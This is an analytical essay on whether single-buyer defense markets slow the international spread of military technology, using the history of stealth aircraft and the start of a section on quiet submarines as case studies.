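# Monopsony defense markets and the spread of military technology

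## What a monopsony is and why it might slow the spread of technology

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, whereas a monopoly is a market with one seller. Major weapons are the usual example, because in most countries the national government is the only domestic customer for a fighter aircraft, a submarine or a ballistic missile. Scholars of military technology argue that when one government pays for a technology, holds the rights to it and forbids its sale or disclosure, the firms that build it have little reason to look for foreign customers or publish what they know, so the technology spreads slowly to other countries. They usually contrast this with artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers raise most of their money privately and need many customers to earn it back.

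Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users. Its speed matters to governments because it determines how long the first country to build a new weapon keeps its lead. That country has hardly any advantage if rivals can field an equivalent in three years, but stays ahead for a generation if they need thirty.

### A market with one buyer

The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony" in 1933. The textbook theory concerns prices. Suppose suppliers will deliver q units of a good only at a price of 10 + q each, and each unit is worth 40 to any buyer. Competing buyers would bid the price up to 40, and suppliers would deliver 30 units. A single buyer does better by buying less. Its total bill for q units is q × (10 + q), so one more unit adds about 10 + 2q. It stops buying when that amount reaches 40, which happens at 15 units and a price of 25.

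A monopsony therefore produces a lower price and a smaller quantity. The calculation doesn't cover the spread of technology, but the natural inference is that a monopsony would encourage it, since a supplier who gets 25 at home should be keen to find a buyer abroad who would pay 40. If defense monopsonies do slow the spread of technology, there must be a reason beyond the number of buyers.

Weapons also have few sellers, which takes the real market further from the textbook model of monopsony. Prime contractors are the firms that hold weapons contracts directly with the US Department of Defense. Their number fell from 51 to fewer than 10 over decades of mergers, according to *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated*, a 2024 analysis by Gregory Allen and Doug Berenson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. When only a handful of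 firms can build a weapon, they have leverage over their one customer, and the two sides bargain. Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, reports that 52 percent of the money the department awarded in 2021 was awarded through competition, but that the rate for major weapons systems was only 15 to 40 percent.

Much defense purchasing is not monopsony, because fuel, food and clothing also have large civilian markets. Driessnack (2025), in *Defense Market(s)*, applies the term to "defense-unique" goods such as combat aircraft, warships and tracked vehicles, and warns against comparing their makers with companies like SpaceX or Palantir, whose valuations rest on expected commercial revenue.

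A government does not always act as a single buyer. In the 1940s and 1950s, the bureaus of the US Navy and the technical services of the Army bought weapons with considerable independence, and two Navy bureaus competed to build missiles. Acquisition Talk's *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations* (2019) draws this history from Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, Harvard researchers who published a large study of weapons buying in 1962, and argues that later central planning ended the rivalry. Several offices could therefore act as separate buyers while one government controlled secrecy and exports, so the number of buyers and the strictness of the rules can vary independently.

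A firm with one customer depends on that customer. Marcus, in *Studies of the Defense Contracting Process*, reported in the early 1960s that three large aircraft makers, Republic, McDonnell and Grumman, sold less than a tenth of their output to anyone other than the government and its prime contractors. When a plant can serve only the defense department, a condition economists call asset specificity, the firm and the department can depend on each other.

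Suppliers depend on the government far more than they once did, however. By the count CSIS uses, firms with little or no commercial business held 6 percent of major US weapons programs by value in 1989 and 61 percent in 2024. Until 1990, Ford owned a subsidiary that built missiles and satellites, and until 2004, Kodak made the optics for American spy satellites. The government was the only domestic buyer of such equipment throughout, so having a single buyer cannot by itself explain why suppliers now do so little commercial business. CSIS points to the budget cuts after the Cold War, which led commercial companies to sell their defense divisions, and to the cost of complying with government accounting and security rules.

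### The defense contract

A contract for a major weapon begins with a specification written by the government. Elmer Staats, then head of the US government's audit office, told a Senate hearing in 1969 that the buyer of weapons is the only market for the product and "takes the initiative in design" (quoted in Acquisition Talk). Sometimes the government specifies technology that has yet to be invented.

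The government then pays to develop the weapons. According to *New technology and the U.S. military industrial complex* (Dunne and Sköns, 2021), during the Cold War it bore the risk, often financed research and development, and sometimes paid for capital and infrastructure. CSIS finds that contractors still keep their own research spending low because they know the department will cover most of the cost of developing the weapons it wants. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses what the firm spends and adds a fee, so an overrun does the firm little harm. Profits are modest (Lockheed Martin's operating margin in 2023 was about 10.9 percent), but the risk is low, and a buyer that needs its suppliers may rescue them, as the US government rescued Lockheed when it got into trouble over the C-5A transport aircraft. This matters for the spread of technology because the contractor has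 usually recovered its development costs before it sells anything abroad.

Payment brings rights. In the United States a contractor can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes under a federal contract, while the government receives a free license to use it. For technical data, meaning drawings, test results and descriptions of processes, the government's rights depend largely on who paid. Where public money covered the whole development, the government may use the data as it sees fit and hand them to another firm. Where the firm paid, the government's rights are narrower. The two sides argue about the boundary at length. Rebesco and Manganiello (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the immense effort that contracting officers put into defining what is and is not government intellectual property. (Both run a company that sells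 AI services to the department, and they favor a different way of buying.)

Classification and export control are two further instruments, and neither involves payment. Classification is a legal order that restricts who may see information on national security grounds. Engineers need a clearance and a work-related reason to see classified material, and they must keep it secret even after they change jobs. Export control requires government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, but it can also apply within a country. Under the American rules for military technology, an engineer who explains a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in a Texas office has exported it.

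Smith lists the government's resulting roles as customer, investor in research, regulator of exports and often owner of the arms company. The government may also market the company's weapons overseas. Governments promote some weapons exports and forbid others, and the same ministry may do both. Driessnack adds that the US government makes the rules on foreign military sales as a sovereign and can change them at any time, a power that no commercial customer has over its suppliers.

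### Funding, ownership and restriction

A government can pay for a technology (funding), hold the rights to it (ownership), or forbid its sale or disclosure (restriction). Weapons programs usually combine these three powers, so discussions of defense monopsony tend to treat them as one, but a government can have any one without the others.

The internet and the satellite navigation system GPS are the best-known cases of government funding without lasting restriction. American taxpayers paid for GPS and for the computer network that became the internet, and both technologies then spread very widely. According to Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), from 1993 the US government deliberately opened maturing information technologies to commercial development around the world, which gave competitors and adversaries as much access as allies.

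Government ownership of an invention can either speed or slow its spread. A government has no profits to protect and may encourage everyone to use the invention, while a firm may keep competitors out by refusing to license its patent. But government laboratories are often unaware that they own something of commercial value, whereas firms have the motive and the channels to sell it. Schmid (2017) reviews both arguments in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* and finds that theory does not settle which effect is larger.

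A government can also restrict a technology it neither paid for nor owns. A privately developed machine tool may need an export license, just as a missile does.

These powers affect each of the ways a technology spreads differently. The most direct way is sale, where a firm delivers a product to a new user, often with training, spare parts and manuals. Publication spreads knowledge without a product, through scientific papers, patents, conference talks and released software. Copying covers reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works), espionage and hiring people who have done the work before. An export control can stop sales almost completely, and classification can do the same to publication. Neither reliably stops copying, but both make it harder because copiers learn from products on sale and published papers.

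Copying also requires know-how, meaning knowledge of how to design and make something. A foreign engineer with a captured turbine blade can measure its shape but may not know how the factory cast it. Much know-how is in the habits of experienced workers and moves with them. Restriction therefore has the most effect when a technology depends on know-how that few people have, and the least when a competent reader could learn everything from a short document.

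### The argument and its history

With these distinctions in hand, the argument that a defense monopsony slows the spread of technology comes down to six steps:

1. One government is the firm's only home customer, and the firm's survival depends on keeping it.
2. That government writes the specification, so the product suits one user and costs more than most others would pay.
3. It pays for development, so the firm does not need foreign sales to recover its costs.
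4. It can refuse permission to sell or publish, so the firm has little to gain by asking.
5. The firm therefore offers little abroad and publishes little.
6. Foreigners who want the technology must copy it or develop it again with few specimens and documents to work from, and that takes them a long time.

Peck and Scherer laid much of the foundation in 1962. They held that a market for weapons in the ordinary sense was impossible, and they complained that public debate used words like "competition" and "price" as if they had their usual meaning there. This affects diffusion through the way buyer and seller exchange information. A commercial firm hears from many customers and suppliers, each of whom may carry an idea elsewhere, while a weapons contractor negotiates with one customer, who largely dictates the design. Schmid, summarizing this literature, describes a relatively closed system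 of feedback with few participants and hence little diffusion.

Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, took up the theme in a lecture to the Engineering Academy of Japan. *Dual-Use Technologies* (Branscomb 1990), named for technologies with both civilian and military uses, dealt with innovation and the spread of technology within and between the civil and military sectors. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues 1992), a book that other scholars usually cite under the name of another of its authors, John Alic, then gave one of the most thorough statements of the argument. It contrasts a system of innovation that government finances and manages with one that answers to private markets. Commercial firms make products in large numbers and replace them within a few years, while military products are made slowly and stay in service for decades. The two systems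 also differ in what prompts a new design, how closely research is tied to production, and how readily people share technology.

Branscomb and colleagues also blamed specific policies. Export controls, classification and intellectual property rules keep knowledge inside the military system. Extreme performance requirements produce goods that civilians cannot afford. Special accounting and disclosure rules are so expensive to follow that few new firms enter the defense market, and firms that have learned to follow them seldom leave. This became the standard view among scholars, although Schmid's own test using patents went against it.

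Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gave the argument its modern form for international politics. Horowitz writes that technologies with only military purposes "tend to spread more slowly" than those driven by commercial incentives, and contrasts stealth, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect, with the railroad. Railroads transformed nineteenth-century warfare because they let an army mass its forces and move them quickly. But merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly, and their demand helped cover much of the world with dense rail networks, so no country could keep a lasting advantage. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, likewise treats the public sector's role in driving an innovation as one factor that shapes its political effects.

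Horowitz complicates the railroad example by noting that every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together. A technology can reach a country long before its army learns to use it well. In Horowitz's wider theory, adoption therefore depends partly on what a military must pay and how much it must reorganize. The two futures sketched for military AI also depend partly on these factors.

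These authors studied different kinds of spread. Branscomb and colleagues mainly asked whether American military technology reached American civilian industry. Horowitz asks how quickly other countries acquire a military capability. Schmid measures a technology's influence on later inventions, and by that standard lists light-water nuclear reactors and stealth among the military-funded technologies that led to little further innovation. Yet utilities in many countries run light-water reactors. A technology can spread widely as a product while leading to few later inventions, so evidence about one kind of spread does not necessarily apply to another.

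Horowitz's claim also differs slightly from the claim about monopsony, because it concerns a technology's purpose rather than the number of its buyers. A purely military product may have dozens of customers if its maker's government allows exports. The two questions are hard to separate for large American systems because, as Rebesco and Manganiello observe, allied purchases closely follow those of the United States. That correlation can be evidence against the monopsony argument as easily as for it, since foreign governments often want exactly what the American military has bought, and a specification written for one user does not necessarily deter them.

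Some good recent evidence on the effect of specifying a product in advance comes from the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of competition for research grants at the same time. It named the product it wanted in conventional competitions and let firms suggest ideas in open ones. Van Reenen, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Opening up military innovation*, found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and left the Air Force more locked in to its existing suppliers. The open competitions attracted different firms, including less established ones, but the researchers present evidence that openness had an effect beyond this.

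Both kinds of competition had the same buyer and the same funding, but they differed in who decided what to build. The results therefore support the part of the argument about specifications and weaken the idea that a single buyer is enough to keep technology out of commercial use. The study measured commercial innovation and military adoption within one country, so it does not show how fast technology spread between countries.

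### An illustrative calculation

The steps about funding and permission are easier to judge with numbers. Those that follow are invented for illustration. Consider a contractor deciding whether to ask its government for permission to export a weapon. Its expected gain is

(chance of approval × margin on the export) − cost of asking − (chance of losing the home contract × value of that contract)

The last term stands for the risk of annoying the only home customer, which contractors do worry about. An engineer at a major defense contractor writes on the blog Naval Gazing (2024) that the first priority of any firm that wants to stay in the business is to avoid "ticking off the government", and traces almost all of the industry's problems to most suppliers having a single buyer.

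Suppose a firm with only one home buyer, its government, is deciding whether to request approval for an export that would earn a margin of $200 million. Asking costs $5 million in lawyers and sales staff, and there is a 2 percent chance of approval and a 5 percent chance of losing a home contract worth $500 million. The expected gain is $4 million − $5 million − $25 million, or −$26 million, so the firm does not ask. If the government is still the only home buyer but approves 60 percent of such requests and never punishes a firm for asking, the expected gain is $120 million − $5 million, or +$115 million, and the firm hires a sales team.

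Changing one condition at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Chance of approval | Chance of losing the home contract | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | −$26 million |
| 2% | 0% | −$1 million |
| 60% | 5% | +$90 million |
| 60% | 0% | +$115 million |

With these figures, the approval rate matters far more than the risk of punishment. The break-even approval rate is 15 percent if the firm fears punishment by its customer and 2.5 percent if it does not. So whether or not it fears punishment, the firm asks for approval when the rate is 60 percent and sells only at home when the rate is 2 percent.

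Having a single buyer raises the expected penalty for asking to export, because it puts the whole home contract at risk. If the same $500 million came from ten independent home customers and only one took offense, the expected penalty would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million, but at a 2 percent approval rate the firm would still expect to lose $3.5 million. A firm with $5 billion of home business would face an expected penalty of $250 million and would not ask even at a 60 percent approval rate. A single buyer can therefore deter exports by itself if the home business is large compared with the export and asking really does put that business at risk. In practice, the customer and the licensing authority also belong to the same government, so a firm may read a low approval rate as a sign that it should not ask.

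The contractor would like to export when its government lets it, but a commercial developer may have to export to recover what it spent on development. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion of its own money on a product and will earn $6 billion from customers at home, after the cost of serving them. It will lose $4 billion without foreign sales, but gain $1 billion if it earns $5 billion abroad.

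The prospect of foreign sales affects whether the developer spends the $10 billion at all. Once that money is gone, it should make no difference, and the developer wants the extra $5 billion for the same reason the contractor wants its $200 million, because more money is better than less. But a developer that expects governments to close the foreign market will not start a project on that scale. A commercial technology that depends on foreign revenue therefore tends to exist only where its makers expect to sell it abroad, while a weapon the state has paid for will exist whether or not anyone exports it. The developer also has a much stronger reason to fight restrictions, because they threaten the investment itself.

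The calculation covers selling a product but not publishing the methods behind it. A developer with a million customers may guard its methods as closely as any navy, because a competitor who learned them could take those customers. Commercial incentives encourage a firm to sell its products widely, but it shares its know-how only when publishing brings it something, such as recruits, reputation or outside improvements to its software.

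### Does the single buyer slow spread, or the restriction?

The numbers have two possible explanations, which make different predictions. If having a single buyer slows the spread of a technology, a weapon with one home customer should spread slowly even when that customer's government is willing to license exports. If government restrictions are responsible, the technology should spread faster when a government relaxes them and more slowly when it tightens them, whoever the customers are. The second explanation also implies that a government could slow the spread of a commercial technology it never paid for.

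A technology may also spread slowly because few states can build it, however many buyers there are and whatever rules apply. In Horowitz's account stealth is a military-only technology, but it is also expensive and complex, and few countries could imitate it for those reasons alone. A case that combines a single buyer, tight secrecy and great difficulty is therefore weak evidence for the effect of any one of them. Cases where only some of these factors are present are more useful, such as when a government bought a weapon from firms that were free to export it, or when outsiders with no access to a secret program arrived at the same invention.

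## Stealth aircraft: one buyer and two firms

Stealth, Horowitz's example of a purely military technology, works by reducing the radar energy that an aircraft reflects back to the sender. The American program of the 1970s and 1980s closely fits the model of a defense monopsony, with one government as the customer and two firms doing the work. Westwick (2021) writes in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the technology had no commercial uses. The history also includes a theory that anyone could read, an offer to sell the aircraft to an ally, and two fighters from one manufacturer that Congress treated in opposite ways. These details make it possible to separate some of the causes that usually occur together.

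### Funding and ownership

By the early 1970s, radars could track aircraft hundreds of miles away. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet-made air defenses destroyed many American-made attack aircraft. In 1974 the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for speculative research, began a program to cut the range of Soviet radars against an American aircraft by a factor of ten.

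This is harder than it sounds. Engineers measure how strongly an object reflects radar by its radar cross-section, σ, and the detection distance R varies only with the fourth root of that number:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Cutting the detection distance tenfold therefore requires a cross-section 10⁴, or 10,000, times smaller. A smaller reduction helps much less, because a radar can still detect an aircraft with a hundredth of the normal cross-section at about 32 percent of the normal distance, more than three times as far away as DARPA wanted.

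Lockheed won the first contest and built a prototype called Have Blue, then the F-117, a small attack aircraft. Northrop received a smaller contract for an experimental surveillance aircraft, Tacit Blue, and in 1981 won the contract for the B-2 bomber. The government paid for these aircraft and had been funding the underlying science since the 1950s, including theoretical work at university laboratories and test ranges that could measure very faint reflections. The firms also funded some of the work themselves. Northrop used discretionary funds to set up a radar physics group in the early 1960s. At Lockheed, the managers of the Skunk Works, its division for secret projects, thought stealth too risky and refused to pay for a key experiment. The work survived because a manager in another division found the money.

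Lockheed and Northrop were fierce rivals with no reason to help each other, but their single shared buyer did have a reason, and it helped ideas spread between them within the stealth program. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, recounts that Northrop's early work on using scattering theory to reduce an aircraft's radar return was neither classified nor proprietary, and that the Air Force made it available to Lockheed. DARPA and the Air Force kept the two teams strictly apart, but an idea also passed from Lockheed to Northrop. When Lockheed's designers considered a flying wing for what became Tacit Blue, DARPA managers liked the proposal enough to drop hints about it to Northrop, which later used a flying wing for the B-2.

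Lockheed did acquire some rights. In February 1979, three inventors filed a patent application for a low-observable aircraft and assigned it to the company (Richelson, 2013). But a patent does not give its owner permission to export, and by then the government had put the work under its tightest secrecy rules.

### What a Special Access Program forbids

The stealth program began at Confidential, the lowest level of classification. The Pentagon later made it a Special Access Program, which limits access to information more strictly than a Top Secret classification does. Westwick dates this change to 1976, while Collier puts the clampdown in 1977. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered the work compartmented. A 1980 article in the CIA's files reported that only a few dozen government officials had known of the program, and Collier writes that only eight members of Congress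 knew of it.

For the firms, this ruled out most of the usual ways technical knowledge spreads. Engineers could not publish their work or even discuss it with colleagues outside the program. In the 1970s, contractors' employees worked under secrecy agreements that filled a gap in the law, which covered deliberate espionage but not leaks. On the B-2, the rules put a barrier between the design offices and the factory floor of the same company.

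The firms could not sell stealth aircraft to other buyers unless the government took the initiative, because they were not allowed to admit that the aircraft existed. The Pentagon acknowledged stealth technology in August 1980, but it kept the F-117 secret from the public until November 1988, seven years after the aircraft first flew and five years after it entered service. It did not tell even Britain about it until late 1985.

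Secrecy was expensive. Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the employee drew a salary but could not work on stealth. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. Collier puts the cost of a fleet of 20 at $44.7 billion. If the 15 percent applied to that whole sum, secrecy accounted for 44.7 − (44.7 ÷ 1.15), or about $5.8 billion, roughly $290 million per aircraft. A company with private investors and many competitors would struggle to absorb that cost, but a defense contractor can pass it on to the government, which required the secrecy.

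Secrecy also appealed to Lockheed because it kept out people the Skunk Works engineers didn't want involved. With few auditors looking on, the company took 20 months to get from contract to first flight with Have Blue and 31 months with the F-117.

### A theory that anyone could read

The mathematics behind stealth came partly from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defense Ministry's main radar institute. Existing theory could not fully account for how objects scatter radar waves, particularly at edges and corners, and an aircraft has many of both. Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, which Richelson dates to 1962, dealt with the additional electric currents that arise near an edge and fade quickly with distance from it. An engineer could then calculate the reflections from the surfaces and the edges and combine them into an accurate total for the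 whole shape. With a computer to do the calculations, a designer could compare shapes before anyone built them.

Ufimtsev published in the open literature. Northrop's engineers used translated Soviet work when they began working on the problem in the late 1960s. In 1971 the US Air Force translated his book, which contained more than 200 pages of mathematical analysis, into English. At Lockheed, the radar specialist Denys Overholser took it to Ben Rich, the head of the Skunk Works, who later called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology."

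Ufimtsev and his institute tried to apply the theory to aircraft, but the Soviet military was not interested and neither classified the work nor used it. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* quotes him as saying later, "Senior Soviet designers were absolutely uninterested in my theories."

This case counts against the idea that a single buyer is enough to hold a technology back. The Soviet state employed Ufimtsev, was the only possible domestic customer for a military application, and had the power to suppress his book. The theory still reached the state's main adversary, because no official with the authority to restrict it saw a reason to. Classification depends on someone recognizing a military use, which is hardest when work is early and abstract. That is also when scientists have the most reason to publish. A customer's indifference may even help an idea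 spread, because officials have little reason to protect work they don't want. The United States also left its own research on radar scattering unclassified for years, and Ufimtsev followed it in American technical publications. By the time the Pentagon imposed its strictest controls, the most useful piece of theory had been in print for over a decade.

News of the program leaked as well. According to Westwick, Soviet readers had learned of stealth from trade magazines such as *Aviation Week* by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies. *Stealth* (O'Toole, 2026) quotes that magazine's January 19, 1976 issue, which already used "Stealth" as the general name for reducing an aircraft's radar, acoustic and optical signatures. Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the program in 1980 because press reports had become too detailed to deny, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harold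 Brown's "Invisible" Aircraft*. A 1988 CIA memo found that one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to the Western press in Soviet writing on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

Secrecy failed to hide the stealth program but did rather better at hiding the design. Magazines mostly reported that stealth existed and what it was for, and their figures were far less reliable. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square meters down to a millionth of a square meter. By the fourth-root rule, the distances at which radar could detect the bomber would differ by a factor of 47. American analysts did not always have better information. Richelson points out that an illustration in a Top Secret 1985 US intelligence estimate, on how the Soviets might react to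 stealth, came straight from *Aviation Week* and showed a speculative design quite unlike the real aircraft.

### The offer to Britain

At the end of 2016, the British National Archives opened a file called Project Moonflower, and newspapers reported that President Ronald Reagan had offered Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher the F-117 in 1986, two years before the public knew of it. The documents largely support this. Reagan arranged for Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to brief Thatcher, who thanked him for "the generosity of the offer of participation." The War Zone's *Reagan Invited Thatcher To Join The Top Secret F-117 Program* quotes a Ministry of Defence letter from December 1986, which records that Weinberger had offered Britain a chance to buy "the current US aircraft." The letter does not name the aircraft, but it was probably the F-117, which was in service by then, while the B-2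 had not yet left the factory.

Britain declined. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence* (2016), a catalogue entry for the letter, summarizes the reason as an unwillingness to buy "while the programme itself remains strictly black," meaning secret. Mahoney (2017), a historian of air power commenting before reading the file, suspected there were other reasons. The Royal Air Force attacked at low level in small groups and was halfway through buying the Tornado, which was designed for such attacks. It would also have bought only a few F-117s, and it is unclear what they would have added.

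Later events give this some support. In 1995, years after the F-117 had become public, Lockheed tried again, offering Britain an improved version with British avionics, but Britain did not buy it. According to The War Zone, there was no chance that Britain would pursue it unless the US Navy bought a related version, and the Navy chose a safer, more conventional aircraft.

The US government was willing to sell the F-117 in 1986 and again in 1995, but the only ally known to have been offered it never bought it. In 1986 secrecy deterred the buyer, because an air force that buys a secret aircraft must hide its bases, train its pilots in secret and defend the spending without explaining it. A calculation of the seller's incentives misses this effect. By 1995 secrecy was no longer a problem, and the likelier obstacle was that Lockheed had designed the aircraft around American needs. This gives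 some support to the claim that a specification written for one buyer deters others, but little to the claim that contractors do not bother with exports, since Lockheed tried to sell the aircraft as soon as it was free to.

### Two fighters from one firm

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two aircraft of the next generation, the F-22 and the F-35. Both are stealth fighters with Lockheed Martin as the prime contractor and the United States as the main buyer. Yet no foreign air force has the F-22, while the F-35 has sold widely among American allies.

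The legal difference is the Obey amendment, a 26-word provision named after Representative David Obey. It forbids the use of appropriated money to approve or license the sale of the F-22 to any foreign government. Because officials cannot issue a license without spending money, the provision effectively bans such sales. Some version of it appeared in every defense appropriations act from 1998 on, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*, written a decade later.

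Australia, Israel and Japan all expressed interest in buying the F-22, and Japan was reportedly ready to pay for modifying it (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Raising Hope with the Rising Sun*). Lockheed Martin was willing to sell, as the Air Force planned to stop at 183 aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) cites the company's estimate that 3,351 of its own employees worked on the F-22, with perhaps 25,000 more at other companies. Foreign orders would have kept the production line open and spread the sunk costs over more aircraft. Even a contractor that has recovered its development costs from the government may still have factories that need work, which gives it a strong reason to look abroad when home orders run out.

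Congress was the main obstacle to exports, rather than the Defense Department, which bought the aircraft. The department was officially neutral, and some of its senior leaders had suggested that they favored foreign sales. The House of Representatives proposed repealing the ban in its defense spending bill for 2007, but opponents prevailed in negotiations with the Senate. The ban was still in force when production ended in 2011, according to National Security Journal.

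Unlike the F-22, the F-35 was "designed from the beginning as a multinational aircraft," according to the Congressional Research Service, and an international consortium helped to develop it. Japan stayed out of the consortium because of its own policy against exporting arms, but it later bought the aircraft, as did Britain. The F-35 is slower and less agile than the F-22, but its radar and avionics are more advanced, so Congress did not simply keep the better technology at home.

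*On F-22s for Japan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Norton Schwartz, then the head of the Air Force, listed three obstacles to exporting the F-22. The first was the export ban. The second was that the aircraft "was not designed from the outset to be exported," and turning it into a version that the United States could safely release would cost a great deal. The third was that the production line might close before anyone had solved the first two problems.

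Schwartz's second point is a valid objection to treating the comparison as a test of the law alone. The F-22 was designed to fight Soviet aircraft, so its unsuitability for export predates the 1998 ban. But it was also unsuitable because officials had decided who would be allowed to have it. Designers who expect foreign customers can separate the sensitive parts early, when doing so is cheap. The difference between the two fighters is therefore one of permission, broadly understood to run from the specification to the export license. The number of domestic buyers was the same in both cases, so it explains none of the difference.

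The F-35's sales also spread the use of stealth aircraft more than the knowledge of how to build them, because an air force can operate a fighter for decades without learning how to manufacture its skin. The Congressional Research Service expected Japan to want to build F-22s under license to learn the engineering. It expected the Pentagon to resist this strongly and to prefer selling a less capable version.

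### Complexity and shop-floor skill

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli offer an explanation that rests on the complexity of weapons and has little to do with markets. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues that, for advanced weapons, latecomers no longer enjoy the "advantage of backwardness" that scholars of international relations have often assumed, which comes from copying what the leader spent years inventing. The complexity of these weapons has grown exponentially since the second industrial revolution, which has changed how industry produces them. The added difficulty of matching the best systems' performance now outweighs whatever copiers gain from globalization and better communications.

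Stealth aircraft are difficult to copy partly because their parts must be so reliable. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli observe that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. If a copier's parts are slightly less reliable, the whole aircraft can be much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft works only if all 1,000 of its components work, and that they fail independently. It works about 90 percent of the time if each component is 99.99 percent reliable, but only about 37 percent of the time if each is 99.9 percent reliable.

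The other part is tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody can fully write down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Westwick's history gives many examples. Many radar-absorbing materials changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity, and a manager on Lockheed's shop floor said it was as if they had a metabolism. Workers had to form the flat panels of the F-117 and the complex curves of the B-2 to tolerances nobody had achieved before. Both firms put designers and production staff in the same buildings so that a machinist could tell an engineer when a part was impossible to make. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviets could not have built Lockheed's earlier SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape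 and weld titanium well enough.

Japan could buy the F-35 but not the F-22, although both are extremely hard to copy. Complexity therefore cannot explain the sales record, and export permission is the better explanation.

The evidence on copying supports Gilli and Gilli. If foreigners were slow mainly because American firms offered them no products and published no papers, access to specimens and documents should have sped them up considerably. The scattering theory was public from the 1960s, and the program's existence from the mid-1970s. In 1999 Yugoslav forces shot down an F-117, which Richelson notes ended up in Russian hands. Yet according to The National Interest, the first Russian stealth fighter prototype appeared only in 2009, 26 years after the F-117 entered service. Lack of money could also explain much of that delay, since the Soviet collapse had stalled earlier work, but the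 theory and the wreck were not enough to produce a quick copy.

The two explanations are hardest to separate when it comes to skill. A Special Access Program limits what engineers may tell their next employer, so secrecy protected the skill that Gilli and Gilli say cannot be stolen. The market may also have made that skill scarce. If no civilian product needs a radar-absorbing skin, no civilian factory learns to make one, and a foreign government must pay the full cost of developing the skill. How far this was true of stealth is uncertain. Westwick saw no commercial use for the technology, but the Congressional Research Service thought that many of the F-22's technologies and industrial processes could have one, and listed their possible appearance in Japanese products among the concerns about selling the aircraft.

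## Quiet submarines: navy secrets and commercial machine tools

Submarine designers try to avoid detection by sound, much as designers of stealth aircraft try to avoid detection by radar. A few navies and their shipyards hold most of the know-how, but some of the machines that shape quiet parts are sold to ordinary industrial customers. In the early 1980s a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold such machines to the Soviet Union. Meanwhile German, Swedish and other yards were selling whole submarines abroad, many of them very quiet. Unlike stealth aircraft, submarines therefore allow us to compare a military secret with the commercial tools that serve it, and to compare two kinds of warship that differ mainly in their engines.

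### What makes a submarine quiet

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel thousands of miles, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) quotes the acoustics expert Ira Dyer as saying that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar is audible off Virginia. By the mid-1970s the West had 22 listening stations across the oceans.

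A moving submarine makes noise in three ways: its machinery vibrates, its hull pushes water aside, and its propeller cuts through the water (Wicken 1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, Norwegian for "quiet propeller in a political storm"). Engineers set engines and pumps on flexible mountings so that less vibration reaches the hull. Machinery noise is hardest to reduce in a nuclear submarine, whose reactor usually needs pumps to circulate its cooling water.

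A propeller makes two distinctive sounds. One comes from cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse because the blades have lowered the water pressure too far. Each blade also produces a pulse when it passes through the uneven wake of the hull and fins. Designers reduce these pulses by making the propeller turn more slowly and by curving the blades backward, so that each blade enters the disturbed water gradually.

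The yard then has to make these parts accurately. As Westwick notes, the United States found that a submarine with an ultra-quiet design would still be noisy if the shipyard's quality control was poor, and Soviet yards apparently struggled with this.

Hardly any of this quieting technology has a civilian buyer. Shipping companies want to reduce cavitation because it wears away propeller blades and wastes fuel, and cruise lines want cabins that don't shake. But no shipping company will pay to make a tanker so quiet that an underwater microphone can't detect it from a hundred miles away.

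### One navy and two shipyards

Only two yards, General Dynamics Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, can build nuclear-powered submarines for the US Navy. They share the construction of each Virginia-class attack submarine, so they are partners as much as rivals.

The government puts what these yards know in a special category called naval nuclear propulsion information. It covers the design, arrangement, manufacture, testing, operation and repair of a warship's reactor plant, whether or not the information is classified. Even an unclassified drawing cannot go to a foreign national without official approval. Sharing the most sensitive material with another country requires a formal agreement between governments, which the president must submit to Congress. Since the propulsion plant is the main source of machinery noise, these rules also cover much of what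 American engineers know about quieting submarines.

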